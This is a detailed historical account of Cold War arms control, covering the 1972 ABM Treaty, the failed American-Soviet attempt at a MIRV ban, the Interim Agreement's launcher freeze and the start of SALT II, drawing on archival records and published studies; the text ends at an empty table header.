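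In April 1972, as the two delegations flew back from a skiing trip to Lapland, Raymond Garthoff of the American delegation suggested a compromise on sites to two Soviet colleagues. Each country could defend its capital and one missile field. Days later in Moscow, Leonid Brezhnev read the idea out to Kissinger as a response to an American proposal. Kissinger, who probably had not heard of it, jokingly called Garthoff "an adviser to your delegation", but he accepted the compromise.

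Moscow's reasons for accepting limits are less clear. CIA analysts noted in August 1970 that the Soviets had cut back their plans for Moscow's defenses, probably because they recognized that a determined attack could overwhelm those defenses. American negotiator Gerard Smith thought the Soviets had accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. They may also have feared that American technology would produce a far better system than theirs. The American records do not establish which reason mattered most.

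### What the treaty banned and allowed

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. Its preamble calls ABM limits "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Article I, which the Soviets proposed, bans any missile defense of a country's whole territory.

Each country could have two sites, one around its capital and one at an ICBM field, with 100 interceptors at each. A site's interceptors had to be within a circle with a radius of 150 kilometers, and the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that neither country could join them. If stopping each warhead took three interceptors, both sites together could stop about 67 warheads, while the United States alone was planning for more than 4,000. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that the treaty also banned rapidly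 reloadable launchers and anti-aircraft missiles upgraded to hit strategic warheads. Agreed statements attached to the treaty extended the ban to interceptors with several independently guided warheads.

The treaty limited radars as well as interceptors because radars take years to build, while a country might be able to produce interceptors quickly and in secret. A country that already had a nationwide radar network would have had a head start on building a national defense if it abandoned the treaty. New early-warning radars therefore had to stand on a country's borders and face outward, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior. The negotiators also capped other large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The limit was three million watt-square meters (a radar's power multiplied by its antenna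 area), with exceptions for tracking satellites and checking compliance. Soviet negotiators asked for 50 million in May but gave way just before the summit.

Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Fixed land-based systems that used new technology, such as lasers, were more contentious. The Joint Chiefs opposed any restriction on future systems. Aleksandr Shchukin, a Soviet negotiator, objected that no serious treaty had ever prohibited something unknown. The two sides resolved this with Agreed Statement D, under which neither would deploy systems "based on other physical principles" until both had discussed and agreed specific limits on them. Research could continue. Nixon had told his delegation to avoid detailed discussion of the subject so as not to reveal American interest. In the 1980s, his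 successors argued over what the treaty had meant.

Each party checked compliance with its own national technical means and promised not to interfere with the other's. This promise was the first treaty protection for the satellites that had made strategic limits possible, although the text never mentions satellites. The parties also agreed not to deliberately conceal things from each other's satellites. A total ban on ABM systems would have been easier to check, since any test would have been a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that American testing could continue.

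The treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission in which American and Soviet officials could raise suspected violations and other compliance questions, though the commission had no power to rule on them.

The treaty had no expiry date, but either party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The notice had to describe those events. Soviet negotiators thought the clause unnecessary, but officials in the Pentagon and on Kissinger's staff insisted on it, partly to leave room for a larger American missile defense later. Smith also stated for the record that the lack of a fuller agreement on offensive arms within five years could be grounds for withdrawal. The United States stayed in the treaty when five years passed without such an agreement, but used the clause to withdraw in 2002.

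### The cut to one site, 1974

Congress would not pay for a site at Washington, and the Soviets had no interest in one at a missile field. At the Moscow summit of 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that limited each country to one site, which it could relocate once. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept its site at Grand Forks, a missile field in North Dakota. Congress ended the Grand Forks program in 1975–76. The Moscow site was still there in 2001, when Burr described it as expensive and of doubtful use.

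## Multiple warheads and the ban that was not agreed, 1968–1975

The United States began deploying multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, in 1970, two years before Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to limit the missile defenses that MIRVs were designed to penetrate. MIRVs let a single missile attack several targets. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, traces the American program to January 1965, when President Johnson authorized it as a hedge against Soviet defenses and a cheap way to add firepower without adding missiles. In 1969, American officials argued over whether to seek a ban while compliance could still be verified. Nixon decided against seeking one, and historians still disagree about why and about whether a ban was ever possible.

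### How one missile attacks several targets

A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. In a MIRVed missile, the main rocket burns for three to five minutes, as Bunn and Tsipis (1983) explain in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*. A smaller rocket stage called the post-boost vehicle then carries all the reentry vehicles onward. It adjusts its course before each release, so that every reentry vehicle starts on its own path. After release they fall unpowered and unguided, reaching their targets about half an hour after launch.

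The older multiple reentry vehicle (MRV) system scattered several warheads around a single target. The American Polaris A-3 carried MRVs, and in 1969 the Soviet Union was testing a three-warhead payload on its large SS-9 missile.

Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at every silo in case one fails or misses. If each missile carries one warhead, the attack takes 200 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. If each missile carries ten, the attack takes 20 missiles, and the attacker still has 80 missiles with 800 warheads.

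In *The ICBM Basing Question*, Hobson (1991) measures this effect by the "price to attack", the number of warheads an attacker uses for each warhead it destroys. If the attacker aims *k* warheads at each silo, each silo's missile carries *m* warheads, and the attack on a silo succeeds with probability *P*, this ratio is *k/(mP)*. With two warheads aimed at each silo and a 95 percent chance of success, the ratio is about 2.1 against single-warhead missiles, 0.7 against missiles with three warheads and 0.2 against those with ten. These figures match Hobson's estimates for American missiles of those three kinds. When the ratio is below 1, the attacker destroys more warheads than it uses. A country that puts MIRVs in its silos therefore makes them more tempting targets, as well as improving its ability to attack the other side's.

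The chance that one warhead destroys a silo depends on its explosive yield, its accuracy and the silo's hardness:

*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²), where *R* = *K* × *Y*^(1/3)

CEP, the circular error probable, is the radius within which half the warheads would land. *R* is the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the silo, *Y* is the yield in megatons, and *K* is a constant that is smaller for harder silos. Bunn and Tsipis give the example of a Soviet warhead of about 550 kilotons with a CEP of 250 meters. Against a Minuteman silo built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch, *R* is about 300 meters. One warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying the silo, and two have an 86 percent chance. If only three-quarters of the missiles work, the chance with two warheads falls to 72 percent.

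Accuracy matters more than yield in this formula. Halving the CEP would raise the first figure from 63 to 98 percent, while doubling the yield would raise it to only about 80 percent. A payload divided into several small warheads could therefore still threaten silos if each was accurate enough.

Bunn and Tsipis warn that such calculations overstate how effective an attack would be. Some errors, such as those caused by an unexpected wind over a missile field, affect many warheads in the same way and do not average out. The first explosions can also destroy the warheads that follow. Calculations of this kind nevertheless produced the later American alarm about a "window of vulnerability".

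A threat to silos also endangers only part of a deterrent. Potter's *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (1977) traces the argument about exchange ratios to scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, who made it in 1962, when both sides had few submarine missiles. By 1969 submarines carried 29 percent of American strategic delivery vehicles but only 14 percent of Soviet ones, and three-quarters of the Soviet force were ICBMs. Accurate MIRVs could therefore endanger a larger share of the Soviet deterrent than of the American one.

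Potter adds that MIRVed missiles that survived an attack could retaliate with more warheads. If 14 of the 100 ten-warhead missiles in the earlier example survived, they would carry 140 warheads, more than the victim's whole force would have carried with one warhead per missile. The victim could still do terrible damage, but the attacker would have 800 warheads left, and either side could gain that lead by striking first.

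### Stop where we are

The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968. Strategic arms talks were about to begin, and President Johnson's instructions for them neither proposed nor ruled out a MIRV ban. If the Soviets offered to halt testing, the delegation was to refer the offer to Washington. Raymond Garthoff, who helped prepare the American position, later argued that Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Rusk would have been ready to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defenses. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that month postponed the talks, so Johnson and Rusk never had to decide whether to propose one.

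Nixon inherited the MIRV test program. In April 1969 Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, urged him to propose to Moscow an immediate moratorium on the tests. Kissinger advised against it because it would "tie your hand on strategic arms questions". In June, 45 members of Congress warned that it would be too late to turn back once testing was complete and large-scale missile defenses were being built.

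Gerard Smith of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to go further than Brooke. His proposal, "Stop-Where-We-Are", would have frozen the number of ICBM launchers and banned MIRVs, mobile ICBMs and further missile defenses. Smith argued that both countries already had enough missiles to retaliate after an attack. A freeze would stop the Soviet buildup, and if Soviet defenses stopped growing, the United States would not need MIRVs to get through them.

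Smith's agency also saw a danger in letting the technology spread. It predicted that the Soviet Union could put up to eight MIRVs on each SS-9 by 1978. Kissinger's aide Laurence Lynn wrote in a memorandum of 24 June 1969 that 400 SS-9s could then launch 3,200 accurate warheads at Minuteman, about three for every American ICBM silo. He wrote that in that case a ban "looks good" and the Safeguard defense, with a few hundred interceptors, looked ineffectual. Lynn and another Kissinger aide, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, came to support Smith's proposal.

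According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from June 1969, Nixon called the idea "a gimmick", useful as propaganda, on which neither side would seriously negotiate. But he asked why the United States could not stop testing for a year. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that the Americans were not yet satisfied with their own MIRVs, while the Soviets might be satisfied with theirs. When Nixon asked whether MIRVs mattered because they could hit additional targets, Wheeler answered, "Targets." Smith said both countries would be worse off in ten years if both had MIRVs, because Soviet missiles had heavier payloads.

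Defense Secretary Laird told the same meeting that one could argue a ban would affect the two sides about equally. Later that month, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to the President's Assistant*, he wanted the administration to discuss whether it could "under some circumstances, eventually accept a MIRV ban", but by September he opposed one.

The Joint Chiefs had opposed it throughout. In August Wheeler (1969), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, listed their objections to a moratorium on tests:

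- The Soviets could gain most of what they wanted from it and then delay a treaty.
- It would stop tests of the Polaris A-3, the main American missile at sea, because that missile carried several reentry vehicles.
- If the Soviets stopped building launchers, the fair exchange was for the Americans to stop building launchers too.
- The Soviets had broken an earlier moratorium on nuclear tests without warning in 1961.

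Wheeler also thought the Soviets might be suspicious. If they had concluded from watching American flights that the technology already worked, they would see the proposal as an attempt to stop them from catching up.

In July 1969 Nixon told Smith to explore Soviet intentions without presenting the full range of possible limits. He refused to let the delegation propose a MIRV ban or ask for Soviet views on one. In October he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue "we really want to hold the line on". The Soviet delegates did not raise MIRVs at Helsinki either. Smith thought they might be waiting for Congress and public opinion to force the Americans to raise the subject. The first talks ended on 22 December without any discussion of MIRVs.

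### The offers of April 1970

The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Senator Brooke asking for an immediate suspension of the deployment of all offensive and defensive strategic weapons. When full negotiations opened in April 1970, each government proposed a MIRV ban that the other was almost certain to refuse.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
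| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American offer would have stopped Soviet development before a single MIRV test. The United States, which had nearly finished testing, could have kept making and storing MIRVs, then deployed them quickly if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet offer would have let Soviet engineers test until they caught up, while American factories stopped work. Washington also could not have verified a production ban, since nobody could photograph the inside of a factory.

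Kieninger argues that the White House designed its offer to fail. The administration could tell Congress that it had proposed a ban, while its demand for inspections, which Moscow had always rejected, ensured that no ban would be agreed. John McCloy, who chaired Nixon's outside advisory committee on arms control, complained to the president in June that the proposal exposed the United States to accusations of being unreasonable. He doubted that the two governments could negotiate a ban later if they dropped it from the package now.

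The administration's own account blamed Moscow. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of briefing points from the month of the Moscow summit, says the Soviets wanted to limit production and deployment but refused the inspections needed to verify such limits. This was true of the Soviet offer, but it does not explain why the Americans demanded inspections for a package that included a test ban, which they could have verified from a distance.

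### Why a test ban had to come early

A flight test is hard to hide because satellites can photograph the preparations and radars can follow the reentry vehicles as they separate and come down. An American intelligence estimate of July 1968 concluded that the United States could detect MIRV flight tests, but could not later tell a missile with MIRVs from one without them.

Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official whom Potter quotes, explained the second problem to a Senate subcommittee. Several small warheads could replace one large one without any change to the outside of the missile. To tell which a missile carried, an inspector would have to arrive at very short notice and either look inside the reentry vehicle or use something like an X-ray at close range. Scoville doubted that the United States would accept such visits any more than the Soviet Union would.

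A test ban avoids this difficulty because a government is unlikely to rely on a weapon that has never flown for its deterrent, let alone for a first strike. But once a country has tested the weapon enough to trust it, it can stop testing and deploy the weapon without breaking the ban.

By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman and scheduled 21 more for the following year. It finished testing in the summer of 1970 and had begun deployment by then. The Soviet Union did not begin MIRV testing until the summer of 1973. For the three years in between, a test ban could still have restrained the Soviet Union but would no longer have protected it against American MIRVs.

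In March 1970, Ronald Spiers of the State Department wrote in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that the United States could already stop testing MIRVs and still deploy them, confident that they would get through Soviet defenses, so Moscow might refuse a ban that kept it from catching up. He called this a problem of negotiation rather than verification, "at least so far as we are concerned".

Spiers still favored a ban on strategic grounds. He expected that without limits the Soviet Union would have up to 4,600 warheads by the end of the decade, 3,300 of them capable of destroying hardened targets. The United States planned to have more than 7,000 warheads by 1976. To make a ban effective, he wanted it to cover tests of every kind of multiple warhead, including the MRVs that both sides already had. Other missile tests would be allowed only if they were announced and took place on agreed ranges.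 He also thought a ban would make sense only alongside low limits on missile defenses. A nationwide defense, even a thin one against China, might spread so many large radars across the country that the other side would want MIRVs to be sure of getting through.

### Why the ban failed

Kieninger calls the decision the "MIRV mistake". In his view, Nixon and Kissinger hoped to regain nuclear superiority through technology, misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would follow, and left the United States facing a larger threat. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", a phrase Kieninger used for his title.

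The word "mistake" describes the outcome better than the decision, because Nixon and Kissinger went ahead despite Smith's warning, the agency's forecast and the advice of Kissinger's own staff. The record of the June meeting suggests one reason. After the discussion of targets, Nixon said that "First strike, counterforce can be an asset". Counterforce is the ability to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons. In 1971 Nixon told the Joint Chiefs that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves". Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the new agreement had confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage.

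These remarks support Green's argument in *The Revolution that Failed* that American leaders deliberately competed for nuclear advantage throughout the 1970s. Green is answering theorists who hold that more weapons are useless once both sides can retaliate, and who blame the continuing race on military organizations and hawkish politicians. The generals did oppose a MIRV ban, but so did the president and his closest adviser, and they overruled officials who argued for stability. Cameron's observation that the missile technology race continued alongside the talks is consistent with Green's argument.

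Kissinger later gave his reasons in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. One was that MIRVs were the only new offensive program Congress was paying for during the Vietnam War, and the administration was reluctant to give it up while the Soviets were adding missiles. This fits a version of Green's theory in which leaders choose how to compete partly by judging what their own political system will allow. The administration could not get money for more launchers, so it had good reason to put more warheads on the ones it had.

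Another of Kissinger's reasons was that the administration doubted Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. This is hard to reconcile with the administration's statements at the time. It publicly justified Safeguard by calling the SS-9 a threat to Minuteman, and Laird warned that MIRVs might turn the SS-9 into a first-strike weapon. By February 1971 Nixon and Kissinger were discussing a new intelligence assessment of the growing danger from multiple warheads on the SS-9, as Garrity and Mahan show from the White House tapes.

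Kissinger also wrote that the Soviets ignored American hints about a ban. They may well have had little interest, since they never raised the subject at Helsinki and their 1970 offer protected their right to test. In June 1969 the CIA thought it had found the first signs of a Soviet MIRV program, and a country that was behind in an important technology had an obvious reason to reject a permanent ban on developing it. But the Soviet Union also had more to lose from American MIRVs, because so much of its force was in silos. Kieninger concedes that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Stop-Where-We-Are. Its silence at Helsinki is weak evidence that it would have refused, because Nixon had forbidden his own delegates to ask.

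Verification was a real obstacle to a ban on deployment or production. It was a weaker objection to a test ban in 1969, though it had some substance. Wheeler worried that the Soviets might test MIRVs on shorter-range missiles or by unfamiliar methods. The Pentagon and the State Department disagreed about how far Soviet multiple-warhead testing had gone. Later events supported the State Department, since Soviet MIRV tests did not begin for another four years. McCloy's committee, the arms control agency and Kissinger's scientific advisers all thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. On this evidence, the demand for on-site inspection was largely a pretext by April 1970, even if some of the officers who supported it were sincere.

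The best chance for a ban was therefore in the first half of 1969, when the Americans had flown only a handful of tests and the Soviets had no MIRV. Even then, a ban would have required limits on missile defenses and a Soviet government willing to trust that seven American flights were too few to produce a reliable weapon. Washington did not propose a ban then because Nixon wanted to keep MIRVs. It is less clear how Moscow would have responded.

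### The Soviet Union catches up

Kissinger's view of MIRVs changed once the Soviets were about to have them. In March 1973 he told Alexis Johnson, the new head of the American delegation, that equal numbers on both sides would do no good because "that just makes it a first strike world again". That spring, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, he offered Nixon three possible limits. Two would have left the Soviet Union with no MIRVs on its ICBMs while the United States kept those it had. The third would have banned MIRVs on heavy ICBMs, which only the Soviets had, and allowed equal numbers on lighter ones.

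Brezhnev rejected a freeze on MIRVed ICBMs in May. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The Americans now had little to trade, since their MIRVs were already in silos and submarines and Brezhnev insisted on equal limits. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers each, high enough for both programs to continue, and SALT II kept the idea of such a ceiling.

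Potter thought in 1977 that it was still practical to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles, the most dangerous kind. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned them, but it never entered into force.

The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVed missiles in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force. Some American projections put the total at 14,000 by the mid-1980s. These were far too high, as Hobson counts about 6,500 in 1990. The arms control agency's 1969 forecast was more accurate, although it was for the SS-9, which never carried MIRVs in service. Its replacement, the SS-18, did carry them, and by 1990 the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each, or 3,080 in all, compared with the 3,200 in Lynn's memorandum.

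## The 1972 Interim Agreement on offensive missiles

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972), a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles, on the same day as the ABM Treaty. Delegations led by Gerard Smith and the Soviet deputy foreign minister Vladimir Semenov had been negotiating since November 1969, alternating between Helsinki and Vienna. But Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, worked out the outline of the deal in private, and Smith did not learn of their talks until May 1971.

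### The secret channel and the May 1971 bargain

Nixon set up private meetings between Kissinger and Dobrynin early in his presidency and kept them from the State Department. By the end of 1970 the formal talks had stalled over the Soviet proposal to limit only missile defenses. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger offered Dobrynin a compromise. The United States would accept a separate ABM agreement if both countries stopped starting new ICBM launchers until they had negotiated formal limits on offensive weapons. According to Garrity and Mahan, the Politburo accepted the principle in February, but Kissinger and Dobrynin argued over the wording until May.

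In February 1971, Dobrynin cabled Moscow that Kissinger was "noticeably apprehensive" about discussing details without expert help, according to *Kissinger Conspired With Soviet Ambassador* (Burr, 2007). Dobrynin could consult specialists in his foreign ministry, but Kissinger could not consult those in the State Department without revealing the talks.

In May, at a dinner in Vienna and then on a long boat trip, Semenov described to Smith a package very like Kissinger's secret offer. Smith had never heard of the offer, so he reported the package to Washington as a new Soviet proposal. According to a transcript published by the U.S. State Department, Kissinger complained to Dobrynin by telephone on 11 May that "apparently our channel is not working properly". Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to propose anything. Kissinger now faced drafting a formal American reply to a proposal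 that was really his own.

Smith, Defense Secretary Laird and Secretary of State William Rogers learned of the deal on 19 May, and Nixon announced it on television the next day. Under it, the two governments would work that year on an ABM agreement and, "together with" it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Kissinger had wanted the word "simultaneously" in the accompanying Soviet letter but settled for Dobrynin's assurance and a memorandum recording the American understanding. Within days the Soviet delegation said it would turn to the freeze only after the ABM terms were complete, and Kissinger had to argue the point again.

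The channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin broke the deadlock. It led to a decision by the Politburo, and it let Nixon hold out for offensive limits when some of his own officials would have accepted an ABM agreement alone. How much time it saved is less clear, because the details the two men had skipped took another year to negotiate.

### Submarines

Submarines were the most troublesome of those details. Burr notes that Kissinger at first agreed to leave submarine missiles out of the freeze. The Soviet Union was building missile submarines quickly, so a limit on silos alone would have let it keep adding launchers at sea.

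By the spring of 1972 Kissinger had brought submarine-launched missiles back into the negotiations, and Brezhnev had handed him a paper proposing a Soviet ceiling of 62 submarines and 950 launchers. The figures seem to have started with the Americans. Kissinger told Soviet officials on 25 May that he had reached 62 himself, by taking the 41 to 43 modern boats that Washington thought the Soviet Union had and adding those it could build by trading in older submarines and ICBMs. He had given his figures to Dobrynin and assumed that Brezhnev was working from them.

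At the Moscow summit the two sides argued about the baseline, the number of submarine launchers the Soviet Union could have before it had to scrap an old launcher for each new one. On 17 May Dobrynin had given Kissinger the text of Moscow's instructions to its delegation, which took 48 modern submarines as the starting point. Kissinger (1972) wired the text to Smith. With 16 launchers on each submarine, the baseline would be 768. The Americans preferred 740. According to a message published by the State Department, they had worked backwards from 950, subtracting the 209 old ICBMs the Soviet Union could trade in to get 741, then rounding.

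The Americans also wanted the 740 to include about 100 missiles on two older classes of submarine, the diesel-powered G class and the nuclear-powered H class. Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, said he took the idea of counting the diesel boats as a joke. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* shows that the negotiators stopped at 6:35 p.m. to see *Swan Lake* and resumed at 11:30. The final text counted missiles on the H class but not those on the G class, unless the Soviet Union put modern missiles on the G-class boats.

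This concession gave the Soviet Union more room to add submarine launchers before it had to scrap anything. The Americans had estimated that it had between 708 and 752 launchers in service or under construction, including those on both older classes. Excluding the 70 or so on the G class leaves 638 to 682. On those figures, the Soviet Union could add 58 to 102 launchers before scrapping any. On Kissinger's estimate of 41 to 43 modern boats, it could add only 22 to 54. Smith first accepted the formula, then cabled to urge a harder line. He warned against "a free ride for the Soviets", a phrase the State Department quotes from his memoirs.

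### What the agreement froze

Article I barred both countries from starting construction of fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but let them finish those already under construction. The agreement does not state how many launchers each side had. In its letter submitting the agreement to Nixon, the State Department (1972) counted 1,054 American launchers and about 1,618 Soviet ones. Other accounts give 1,607 for the Soviet Union. Moscow supplied no figure, so the Soviet total depended on American satellite photographs and on which unfinished silos the analysts chose to count.

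Article II barred both countries from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for ICBM types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ones. Only the Soviet Union had a modern heavy ICBM, the SS-9. The Soviets could keep 313 of them, according to the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*.

Article III and a protocol set the submarine limits. Each country could go above its baseline only by retiring an equal number of old launchers, so adding the ICBM total to the submarine ceiling gives too high a number for either side.

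| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, baseline | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,360 |
| Older ICBM launchers available to trade in | 54 | 209 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| ICBM launchers left at that ceiling | 1,000 | about 1,410 |
| Total at that ceiling | 1,710 | about 2,360 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

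Nixon privately promised Brezhnev not to build the three extra submarines that the American ceiling allowed. Brezhnev said he was not sure Soviet industry could reach 950 launchers within the current Five-Year Plan. He was bargaining, but if he meant it, the Soviet ceiling was no lower than what the Soviets planned to build.

The rules on verification, disputes and withdrawal matched those of the ABM Treaty. Brezhnev suggested making the agreement last ten years or making the submarine figures permanent. Nixon refused. "People can count: 950—710—the United States is behind," he said, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

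### What it left free

The agreement limited launchers and very little else:

- *Warheads.* Without a MIRV ban, these were unlimited. The State Department's letter pointed out that the United States could go on fitting its silos for the Minuteman III and its submarines for the Poseidon, both MIRVed missiles.
- *Accuracy.* Article IV allowed modernization and replacement.
- *Heavy bombers.* The United States had far more of them.
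- *Mobile ICBMs.* Washington wanted a ban because they would be hard to count. Moscow replied that neither side had any, as a commentary printed with the *Interim Agreement* explains. The Americans dropped the demand on 20 May and stated that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.
- *Forward-based aircraft.* These were American planes in and around Europe that could reach Soviet territory. The Soviet Union regarded them as strategic weapons and the United States did not.

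Moscow also wanted to count the missile submarines of America's allies. Semenov declared that the United States and its NATO allies could have up to 50 modern boats between them, and that the Soviet Union would build more if the allies went beyond their existing programs. Smith rejected the claim.

The first item on the list explains why Washington accepted about 650 fewer launchers. In 1972 American missiles and bombers carried about 5,700 warheads and Soviet ones about 2,500, and the gap was about to widen. The United States was planning for 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each and 496 Poseidons with about ten each. Counting one warhead on each of its other 664 missiles, its missile force would carry nearly 7,300. Almost every Soviet missile still had a single warhead, so the 2,360 Soviet launchers meant about as many missile warheads.

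The United States was also giving up very little, since it had no plans to add missile launchers during the five-year freeze and the Soviet Union was still building them. Brezhnev complained at the summit about press reports of ten new American submarines with 24 missiles each. Nixon and Kissinger answered that none would enter service before the freeze ended.

The bargain's weakness was that the American lead in warheads would last only until the Soviet Union put MIRVs on its larger and more numerous missiles. Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative on the delegation, objected to an interim deal. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he expected Congress to lose interest in Safeguard and other strategic programs once there was an agreement, which would leave Washington with nothing to trade for real reductions.

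### Large missiles in small holes

American officials worried most about the size of Soviet missiles. A limit on heavy ICBMs would achieve little if the Soviet Union could replace the small SS-11 with a much bigger missile and still call it light. The Soviet delegation refused to agree on a definition of "heavy", so the Americans tried to limit the size of the silos.

Brezhnev was impatient with the question of missile size. "You cannot put large missiles into small holes," he said on 23 May, in an exchange quoted in *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control* (Aftergood, 2010). Kissinger told him it was more complicated than that. In his talk with Nixon, Brezhnev nevertheless agreed that there should be no significant increase in the size of "silos and missiles". He himself raised the danger that a right to "replacement" as well as modernization might let either side bring in a new type of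 missile with greater volume. Kissinger replied that the two sides had agreed on that word long before. Nixon then told Brezhnev they could forget about mobile ICBMs, since they had settled the question of missile size.

The signed text limits only the size of the silos, so it did not settle the size of the missiles. Negotiators in Helsinki and Moscow were working on the wording at the same time. In Helsinki on 22 May, members of the two delegations agreed to ban "significant" increases. In Moscow, Soviet officials offered Kissinger a ban on any increase, and he obtained Washington's approval for it. On 25 May the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, returned to the looser wording and presented it as a concession. "No, we don't want your concession," Kissinger told him. Smirnov could point out that the American delegation in Helsinki had just formally proposed the looser version. The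 final text kept "significantly", and Smith and Semenov agreed that it meant no more than 10 to 15 percent.

Even that limit left room for much larger missiles, because a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more volume (1.15³ = 1.52). A new missile could also fill more of its silo than the old one had.

On the day of the signing, the American delegation stated for the record that the United States would regard any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM in service, the SS-11. The Soviet side had not accepted this definition, so it was not bound by it.

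In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began putting a new missile, the SS-19, into converted SS-11 silos. It weighed about twice as much as the SS-11, had several times the throw-weight and carried six MIRVed warheads. Article II would have forbidden the conversion under the American definition of a heavy missile, but the agreed text allowed the Soviet Union to call the SS-19 light. The Soviet Union eventually deployed about 360 SS-19s, with 2,160 warheads, without exceeding any limit in the agreement.

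Kissinger's methods were only partly to blame. The State Department's editor describes Kissinger's messages with Smith as "a dialogue of miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding", and a better-coordinated team might have got Brezhnev's words about missiles into the text. But Soviet designers were already working on the SS-19 in 1972, so the Soviets had good reason to refuse any definition that would cover it. To insist on one, Nixon would probably have had to be willing to leave Moscow without an agreement.

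### Congress and the Jackson amendment

Because the freeze was not a treaty, it needed simple majorities in both houses of Congress instead of two-thirds of the Senate. The House approved it 330 to 7 on 18 August 1972, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*.

The Senate took longer. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, objected to the unequal numbers. The administration answered that American bombers, overseas bases and multiple warheads made up for the difference. Jackson replied that "you cannot freeze technology", and that in a permanent treaty technology could not "substitute for numbers", according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). He proposed an amendment asking that any future treaty "not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" the Soviet limits. The administration accepted the principle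 of equal numbers only after the Foreign Relations Committee had sent the agreements to the full Senate without reservations and Jackson had dropped a tougher proposal, which threatened to end the freeze if the Soviet Union carried out a huge buildup.

The Senate adopted the amendment on 14 September by 56 votes to 35, according to Voteview. Nixon signed the joint resolution on 30 September, and the agreement entered into force three days later.

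Equal numbers of launchers would still have left the Soviet Union ahead in throw-weight. In October 1972 Nitze told other officials that the next agreement would need equal limits on throw-weight as well.

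## SALT II, signed but never ratified, 1972–1986

Talks on a treaty to replace the Interim Agreement opened in November 1972 and lasted through three American presidencies. The Jackson amendment had made it hard for the United States to accept unequal limits again, and in November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal ones. Each country could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in any mix, including up to 1,320 launchers for MIRVed missiles.

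Disputes over two weapons kept the United States and the Soviet Union from finishing the treaty, because each government wanted its own weapon left out of the limits. One was the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber that some Americans thought could reach the United States. The other was the long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead, in which the United States was well ahead.

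President Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 wanting much lower numbers. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on the talks quotes him as saying he was "wiping the slate clean of the packages Kissinger put forward". In March his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, took two proposals to Moscow. The first would have cut the total to between 1,800 and 2,000 and reduced the Soviet force of 308 heavy missiles to 150. The second kept the Vladivostok numbers and postponed the argument over the Backfire and cruise missiles. The Soviets rejected both. Brezhnev would not abandon terms that had taken so much bargaining, and the deeper cut was one-sided, since the United States had no modern heavy missiles to give up in return. Over the next two years the negotiators returned to the Vladivostok terms, with slightly lower ceilings. Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on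 18 June 1979.

### Ceilings within ceilings

*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project) sets four ceilings, each covering a subset of the weapons counted under the one before. The overall ceiling starts at 2,400 and falls to 2,250 in 1981. The table compares the ceilings with the forces each side declared on the day of signing, and this time the Soviet Union supplied its own figures.

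| | Ceiling | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
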